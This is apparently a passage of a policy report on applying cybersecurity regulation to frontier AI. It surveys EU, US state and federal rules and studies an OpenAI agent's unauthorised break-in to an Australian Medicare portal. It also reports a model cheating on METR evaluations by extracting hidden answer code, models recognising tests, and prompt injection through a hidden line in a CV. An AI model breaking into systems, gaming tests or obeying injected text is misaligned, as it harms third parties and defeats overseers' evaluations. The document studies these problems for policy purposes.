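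The assistant can also do harm when nobody attacks it. It might explain to a user how to watch the neighbours' monitor, or it might break into a shop's website while looking for a discount. People who call for AI that is safe or secure by design often mean that the developer should build the model so that it neither causes such harm nor helps others cause it.

Protecting a model from attackers helps keep its behaviour safe, because someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to drop its safeguards. But a well-protected model can still behave unsafely. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government website, although nobody had attacked OpenAI. A law that dealt only with protecting models would not have covered the break-in.

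### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The strictest model rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if the developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the model. The threshold in American state laws is 10^26. With 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, a developer would pass the European threshold in under 12 days and the American one in about 116.

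Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duty is meant to protect both, while evaluation and risk reduction mostly address how the model behaves. Every duty except incident reporting is a risk-management duty, because the act sets the aim and lets the company choose the measures.

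In July 2025 the Commission published a more detailed code of practice, which independent experts had drafted. Signing is voluntary. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply, and others have to show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories must write a safety and security framework that says what level of risk they will accept and how they will stay below it. They must also set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to defend against, including at least their own staff and outsiders who don't work for a government. An appendix lists measures such as multi-factor authentication and strong encryption of stored weights. The list is the closest the European rules for models come to a checklist, but a company may substitute other measures that achieve the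 same objectives.

The company sends the full framework to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. It has to publish only summaries, and only as far as they help to assess or reduce systemic risks. European regulators therefore learn more than the public does, as they do with data breaches.

The code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

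| What the incident led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models directly or through experts, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

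The act's rules for high-risk systems, which take effect later, come closer to a design mandate. Article 15 requires such a system to be accurate, robust and secure and, where appropriate, to withstand both inputs crafted to make it fail and tampering with its training data. The maker must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. These duties fall on the system's maker, not the developer of the model inside it. A company that builds recruitment software on a rented frontier model is in a similar position to the hospital with the scanner, because it can filter the model's inputs and outputs but usually can't repair the model itself. The act does require the model's developer to give the company technical documentation.

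### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws. All three are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to large developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, how it responds to the risks it finds and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.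 The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

Developers must publish a report on each new model before or when they release it. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, normally every three months. These summaries matter because companies often run their most capable models internally for some time before selling them.

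All developers covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, depending on its severity. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum for one violation is 0.005% of that revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million.

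A large developer also breaks the Californian law if it doesn't follow its own framework. Suppose one company promises that three outside teams will test every model but uses two, while another promises "appropriate" testing and uses one. The first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the first tested more. The public could criticize the second company's vague promise, and such criticism is the law's main check on the content of a framework.

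New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and it now uses the same $500 million threshold. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

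Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large developers will have to commission an independent audit every year, which no other state requires. In California, a company's own staff can be the only people who know whether it follows its framework, unless an employee speaks up or the state investigates. An auditor can check this directly, as the auditors of American grid operators do, but only against the standard that the law or the company has set.

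### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It began as a bipartisan bill in July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, described a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised version drops that aim, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

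The July version required large developers to register, publish a framework and undergo an annual compliance audit, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The regulator, the US attorney general and participating states would receive the audit report, and the public would see a redacted copy. The bill's catastrophic-risk thresholds resembled California's, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) excluded risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

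The July bill's penalties were much heavier than California's. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* puts them at up to $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order, with up to ten years in prison if the breach was wilful. A company that reported an incident 20 days late could owe $20 million under the bill and $1 million in California.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them, with independent organisations doing the checks, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The White House has already given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, without a statute requiring it.

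The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, the regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

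The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had published an outline two weeks earlier. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the bill a floor that states may build on and promises civil penalties and emergency powers. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

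The clearest design requirement is in a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). An inspector could ask a developer to demonstrate the switch, much as she could compare the passwords on two cameras. It would be harder to demonstrate that the switch works on a stolen copy of the weights.

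### Sorting the duties

The table sorts the main duties in these laws and bills into the four kinds of cybersecurity rule.

| Duty | Where it appears | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Don't break into computers | No new offence in these laws | Computer misuse law |
| Report serious incidents | EU, California, New York, Illinois; FRONTIER and SAFE bills | Closest to breach notification law |
| Write a safety framework | EU code, California, New York, Illinois; FRONTIER and SAFE bills | Risk-management duty |
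| Evaluate models and reduce the risks found | EU | Risk-management duty |
| Protect the model weights | EU; California, as part of the framework | Risk-management duty |
| Undergo annual independent audits | Illinois from 2028; FRONTIER bill | Risk-management duty |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | California; FRONTIER bill | Weak design mandate |
| Resist tampering before sale | EU, high-risk systems only | Design mandate |
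| Get approval before release | MONITOR bill | Design mandate |
| Meet government safety standards | SAFE bill | Design mandate |
| Be able to shut the model down | AI Kill Switch bill | Design mandate |
| Pay for harm to third parties | SAFE bill | Liability, outside the four kinds |

Two of these classifications are debatable. A required report on a new model counts as a design mandate because it is a condition of release, like the contact for reporting security flaws that British law makes manufacturers publish. But a company could release a dangerous model and comply by describing it accurately. Approval before release is a design mandate only if the regulator refuses models that lack certain properties. If the regulator checks only that the developer has done its own tests, approval is more like an inspection of the developer's risk management.

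Frontier developers do not yet face fixed design requirements for their models. Every rule in force or due to start in January 2027 requires reporting, risk management or publication. The design mandates are either proposals or rules for particular uses of AI.

AEI supports the current approach, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A law written in 2023 might have required chatbot tests that are of little use for assessing agents that work unsupervised for days. A company can update the tests in its own framework without waiting for legislators.

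Others argue that companies shouldn't write the rules they have to follow. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to the US Senate from a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, and said transparency alone would keep falling short. They also opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

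The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone knows enough to write a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, made the sceptical case in comments on a proposed federal framework. It pointed out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and that the proposed remedy was to develop them later with the companies being measured. Daniel's short list of security basics has no equivalent yet for safe behaviour, but engineers can borrow much more from ordinary cybersecurity to protect model weights.

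### Standards and guidance

Government agencies have published much advice on protecting AI systems, nearly all of it voluntary. In November 2023 the British and American cybersecurity agencies issued guidelines for secure AI development with agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation, and advise developers to take responsibility for their customers' security. In 2025 the British government published a code of practice with 13 principles for AI security, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification. Britain's mandatory rules for connected products also began as a voluntary code.

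The US standards agency, NIST, added a supplement on generative AI to its secure software framework in 2024. The now-withdrawn form that software suppliers had to sign for federal agencies drew on the same framework. The research institute RAND has proposed five security levels for model weights, from stopping amateurs to stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. None of the laws in force makes such a scale mandatory, but legislators could do so, for example by requiring developers to reach a given level before training a model above a given size.

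Newer advice covers AI agents. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists recommendations from Australia's signals intelligence agency, including requiring human approval for high-impact actions, monitoring agents continuously, isolating them, and giving them more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. The agency also pointed organisations to joint guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This advice is for organisations that adopt agents, but developers who test them face the same risks.

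### When the Cyber Resilience Act covers AI

The Cyber Resilience Act contains the most demanding design mandate that applies to any AI product, but it covers products because they are connected software or hardware, not because they contain AI. It covers the baby monitor with a voice assistant, along with any servers that one of the monitor's functions depends on, if the maker designed them or had them designed. It probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model that the maker rents from an AI company over the internet.

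The act also generally excludes chatbots that people use only through a website, but it covers the same company's phone app. Model weights that anyone can download are harder to classify. They resemble software, but the act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and its requirements, such as automatic security updates, were designed for ordinary programs.

If a product falls under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, its maker can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act. Both laws' cybersecurity requirements concern protection from attackers, so a monitor whose assistant gives dangerous medical advice can still comply with the Cyber Resilience Act as long as nobody tampered with it.

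### The Medicare portal

The breach of an Australian government website shows how these reporting duties work in practice. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on emails and text messages the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute. It then got the server behind a Medicare statistics portal to carry out its instructions without a password.

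The agent read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The portal held statistics, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
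|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | About 92 |
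| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

While reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, OpenAI discovered that its agents had breached Australian government websites without authorization. It emailed its report to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that the company admitted it should have told the government sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

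Older laws fit the case badly. Computer misuse law generally requires a person who meant to gain unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Breach notification laws would have put any duty on Services Australia, not OpenAI, and the agent apparently didn't reach personal information.

California's law was in force, but it probably didn't require a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if there are more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The fourth part covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but this agent targeted somebody else's server. The three state laws are very similar, and those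 of New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

Whether the EU code required a report is less clear. OpenAI signed the code, and a break-in by its model could well count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which it would have had to report within five days. But the victim was outside the EU, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that an internal test falls within that exemption. The Commission could answer that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that a test reaching a live government website meets that description.

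The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have been the most likely to require a report. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, counts four triggers in the Act's definition, three of which, including loss of control, require no harm. On that reading, any model that breaks out of its test environment triggers a report within 72 hours. The Medicare agent broke into another organisation's system, which isn't quite the same, but it was plainly acting outside its developer's wishes.

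The next table assumes that each rule had been in force, that it covered the breach and that the clock started on 12 August.

| Rule | Would it have covered the breach? | Who would have received OpenAI's report | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | California's Office of Emergency Services | 27 August |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably not, and not yet in force | New York State | 15 August |
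| EU code of practice | Disputed | The Commission's AI Office | 17 August |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Probably, but only a bill | US Commerce Department | 15 August |

The Illinois law would not have required anything in 2026. The SAFE AI Act's outline includes incident reporting, but its liability provision is the most relevant because the agent took an unintended action against a third party. Under that provision, Australia could have tried to recover the cost of its investigation. Stone (2026) calls for something close to this in the title of *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*.

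None of the recipients in the table is Australian. If OpenAI had reported on the earliest date, 15 August, Services Australia would still have had to wait for an official in Albany or Washington to pass on the news. Unlike breach notification laws, these AI laws mostly don't require anyone to notify the victim. An intrusion differs from a data leak because the victim has a flaw to fix and may not know it exists.

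A deadline would also have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to email the agency, 83 in total. A rule requiring notice to the agency within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the second period to three days and the total to 57. To shorten the first period, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in when it happens. California's law requires large developers to describe how they manage risks from using models internally, but it doesn't prescribe any monitoring.

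The number of reports a regulator receives depends heavily on how legislators define an incident. A narrow definition produces almost none, as happened under Britain's 2018 rules, while one that counts every escape from a test environment may produce more than the regulator can read. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later still had not settled which incidents must be reported.

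OpenAI has since changed its procedures voluntarily. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in October and described new internal measures against rogue agents. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. To hear about the next breach directly, it will have to require developers abroad to notify the owner of any system their models break into.

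## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

A duty to notify would tell the next government about a break-in sooner, but it wouldn't stop an agent from breaking in. To do that, a law would have to change how developers build or run their models. The obvious cybersecurity rule to copy is the design mandate. The argument for copying it rests on five premises:

1. Makers can prevent the harm more cheaply than users.
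2. A known remedy exists, and legislators can write it down.
3. Outsiders can check whether a maker has applied it.
4. Makers can correct the product after release.
5. The harm won't simply move to makers the law doesn't reach.

Britain's ban on default passwords is a useful benchmark. Giving each camera its own password costs the maker little, the rule fits in one sentence, and an inspector can check it by comparing two cameras. But makers can't always fix cameras they have already sold, and many of the devices that Mirai hijacked were in countries where British law doesn't apply. So a rule can be worth having even if some of its premises are only partly true.

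### Makers can prevent the harm more cheaply than users

When Google turned on two-step login for 150 million people, it saved each of them from having to do it themselves. Frontier AI looks similar, because one developer trains a model that many companies pay to use. Suppose 2,000 companies build products on the same model, and each would have to spend $50,000 a year on filters to stop it from giving dangerous advice, for a total of $100 million a year. If the developer could get the same result with $10 million of extra training, it would make sense to put the duty on the developer.

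*We have already failed to secure AI*, a 2023 essay in the security industry newsletter Venture in Security, uses the history of cloud storage to argue that AI providers should build in security from the start and make the safest settings the default. Amazon's customers kept accidentally leaving their files open to the internet, and the leaks went on for years until Amazon made the default settings private.

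However, a model's developer doesn't know what its customers will connect the model to. The baby monitor's assistant can email the family's video to a stranger only because the monitor's maker gave it access to both the video and the email account. The maker can remove that access in minutes, while the developer may not know that it exists. Part of the duty to protect the video therefore belongs to the maker instead of the developer, but none of it belongs to the family. The developer is best placed to control what the model learns and who can copy its weights, and the maker is best placed to control what the model may do in the product. A law that puts every duty on the developer wouldn't require the maker to limit the assistant's access, which is the easiest way to protect the video.

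### A known remedy exists, and legislators can write it down

Prompt injection, the hijacking of a model through hidden instructions, resembles an older attack called SQL injection. A website may ask a visitor for her name and paste the answer into a database command. If she types part of a command instead, the database may run it and give her everyone's records. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which a legislator could require in one sentence. These queries keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never treats the text as a command.

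David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection has no remedy as thorough as the one for SQL injection, and that there is a good chance it never will. A language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. When a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, the model may follow a hidden line in which the applicant tells it to approve the CV.

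Developers can still make the attack harder by trying to detect hidden instructions, marking outside text as data, or training the model to give priority to its real instructions. But an attacker can keep rewording the message. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and the attacker tries 50 independent wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A developer could easily comply with a law requiring a filter that attackers could easily get past.

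David C recommends assuming that someone will trick the model, and using ordinary software to limit the damage. He cites the rule that when a model reads text from an outside party, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger has no right to email a family's video, so the assistant loses that right when it reads the stranger's web page. Legislators could write this rule into law, and an inspector could test compliance by planting instructions on a page.

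This remedy limits a product far more than an immobiliser did. An assistant that reads a hotel's website could no longer pay for the room with the family's card. The Record reported that one of the people who proposed it had acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Legislators could make the rule less restrictive by letting the agent go ahead if a person approves the payment, though people who see many such requests may stop reading them.

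Waiting also has a downside. Hackers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks did not peak until around 2010, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies will repeat this with prompt injection as they build AI into most of their software.

Legislators could also require developers to leave a dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. It then tested how well the model and a version trained with that material could exploit real software flaws.

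| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The version without the cuts provides a real counterfactual, which studies of cybersecurity rules almost never have. Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the uncut model had gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the cuts reversed only 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth.

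The rest of the gain probably came from general programming skill, since a model that can work out why a program fails can often find ways to break it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, across hundreds of areas. The model scored 65.7% on a demanding coding test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

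If a law had required developers to remove cyberattack material, Moonshot would have complied fully and still released a model that solves four out of five hacking tasks. Legislators could instead cap the score on such tasks and let developers decide how to stay below it. But a cap low enough to hinder criminals would also hinder people who fix software, who need the same skill, as Anthropic's search for flaws shows. Developers that run their models on their own servers can leave the skill in, train the model to refuse suspicious requests, and give full access only to vetted customers. This doesn't work for open models, because users can retrain them to stop refusing.

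### Outsiders can check whether a maker has applied it

A regulator can buy a baby monitor to test it, but not a model that a company uses only internally. In late 2026, two developers voluntarily began letting outsiders in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

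A month later OpenAI announced a pilot with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

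Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators employee-like access in September, and critics say the company's pilot falls well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but thought the pilot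 didn't meet Altman's pledge.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what outsiders can add. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that in the private version Anthropic put the estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. After 11 weeks with the company's records and researchers, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. The polls measured something different, but a regulator that relied on them could badly misjudge the pace.

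The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of the company's, which is still an improvement because METR does contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

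A law could solve the problem of access by giving a regulator the unredacted evidence and the right to demand more, but the problem of measurement would be harder to solve. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

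| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the test to measure reliably |

A law that imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours would have exempted GPT-5.6 Sol under one of METR's three estimates and covered it under the other two. METR didn't consider any of the three robust, but it could still judge from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals. METR also noted that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so the evaluation shouldn't be treated as formal oversight.

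Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, a problem that camera inspectors don't face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught incidents such as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident arose much earlier in development, so inspecting models just before sale, the standard method for devices, would come too late.

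Frontier AI is easier to supervise in one respect, because few companies build it. If a law covered ten developers, placing six evaluators in each would take 60 people. Doing the same at the 491 device makers that Copper Horse examined in 2025 would take 2,946, and those are only the makers of popular devices. Finding 60 people with the right skills may be hard, but a regulator could know every company it supervises, which is impossible for a regulator of unbranded vehicle trackers.

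### Makers can correct the product after release

Old devices stay insecure for years because their owners keep using them and many makers don't send updates. In the earlier example of 10 million cameras, 1.5 million still had default passwords three years after the law. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, so an insecure version could be out of use within a day.

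Open models, by contrast, cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them, as Constantin points out. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warns that the hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. If Moonshot later discovers that K3.1 Pro can attack hospital equipment, it can change the version on its own servers, but every downloaded copy will keep the ability.

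Open weights make a model easier to check. Maier (2026) observed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could verify its figures until it published the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November. Once they are public, researchers with enough hardware can test the released model, but not the uncut version.

Since a developer can't correct an open model after release, the argument for requiring safeguards beforehand is stronger for open models than for hosted ones. But users can undo most safeguards. They can train away a refusal and, in principle, train a missing skill back in. Restoring a skill takes suitable data and expensive computers, so leaving it out should last longer than training the model to refuse. Moonshot's result suggests that developers can leave out little this way without making the model worse at programming.

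### The harm won't simply move to makers the law doesn't reach

When police disrupted LockBit, rival gangs took over some of its business, and car thieves switched to older cars without immobilisers. The Kimi figures illustrate how the same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a criminal always uses the open model with the highest hacking score. Moonshot's cuts would move him from K3.1 Pro, at 90.5%, to DeepSeek's model, at 85.7%. The cuts lowered the score of Moonshot's own model by 9.5 points, but the best score among open models fell by only 4.8 points, so displacement cancelled about half of the benefit.

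Laws on closed models have a similar limit. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If a law kept a dangerous skill out of every closed model, attackers might get it from an open one about half a year later, unless the law also covered developers of open models.

Half a year is still useful if defenders spend it fixing flaws. So far they have been slow, patching only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November. The length of the gap may depend partly on what the leading developers do. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, a practice called distillation. If he is right, requiring leading developers to guard against distillation could slow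 developers that the law doesn't reach.

A law in a large market can also affect products and companies elsewhere. A camera maker that improves its products for Britain often sells the better version in other countries, and AI developers abroad have a reason to follow European and American rules because they want customers there. That pressure is weaker on a company that gives away its model weights, because blocking its paid service doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded.

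### Protecting model weights from theft

The premises hold to different degrees for different harms, such as a thief copying a developer's weights and an agent doing something harmful that nobody told it to do.

| Premise | Theft of the weights | An agent's own misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Makers can prevent it more cheaply | Yes | Yes for agents the developer runs, partly for others |
| A known remedy exists | Yes against most criminals, doubtful against the strongest states | Yes for containing an agent, no for making it behave |
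| Outsiders can check | Yes, but mostly in confidence | Partly |
| Makers can correct it later | The defences, but not the theft | Usually, once someone notices |
| The harm won't move | Partly | Mostly |

Only the developer can protect its model's weights, since the people a thief might harm have no access to its servers. Developers already have a strong reason to do so, because the weights are among their most valuable assets. But while a theft would lose the developer some business, any attack the thief carried out with the model would harm the public. The developer will therefore probably spend less on security than the risk justifies.

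Many of the remedies are ordinary security measures, such as encrypting the weights, limiting who can access them and requiring two-step login. Another is to cap how fast data can leave the computers that store them. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, according to Maier. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about 37 minutes over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second.

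Customers receive mostly text, which is tiny compared with a model's weights. If the developer capped outgoing data at 4 megabytes a second, enough for about a million short words, copying the weights would take at least eight days and leave no room for customers' traffic, so someone would notice. A legislator could set the cap as a number, and an auditor could test it by trying to send out a large file. A thief could compress the weights or bribe an employee to carry out a disk, so the cap would have to come with other measures. Those measures are also less reliable against stronger attackers, which is why RAND's five security levels extend to the most capable states.

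An auditor could also hire a team to try to steal a model's weights. Publishing the results would help real thieves, so the auditor would have to give them to a regulator instead, and the public would learn little. The public would lose less from this than in METR's case, because it would be clear whether the team got the weights out, and no one would have to interpret a disputed measurement.

A developer can repair weak defences at any time, but it can't retrieve a stolen copy of its model, just as Moonshot can't recall a download. A weight-security requirement would therefore have to apply before the developer finishes training. It would also have to cover every developer with a comparable model, or thieves would turn to the least protected one. There are few enough developers to make this feasible within the countries that pass such a law. But a thief who fails can wait for an open model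 of similar ability. Much of the benefit of weight security is therefore a delay of months.

Such a rule would apply to the developer's own network rather than to a product it sells, so it wouldn't strictly be a design mandate. The closest precedents are the standards for American grid operators and for shops that handle card data. Auditors can find violations of these standards, but nobody knows how many attacks the standards have prevented. Woods and Seymour object that the results of mandatory checklists depend on how well each organisation carries out the measures, and this objection also applies here. A regulator could address it better with ten developers to supervise than with thousands of shops.

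### Preventing an agent's own misconduct

The owner of a website can fix the flaw that an agent used, but there are millions of websites and only a few companies develop frontier agents. When a developer runs its own agent, as in the Medicare breach, it chooses the agent's task, tools and internet access. When customers run an agent, they make some of these choices, much as the baby monitor's maker decides what its assistant may do.

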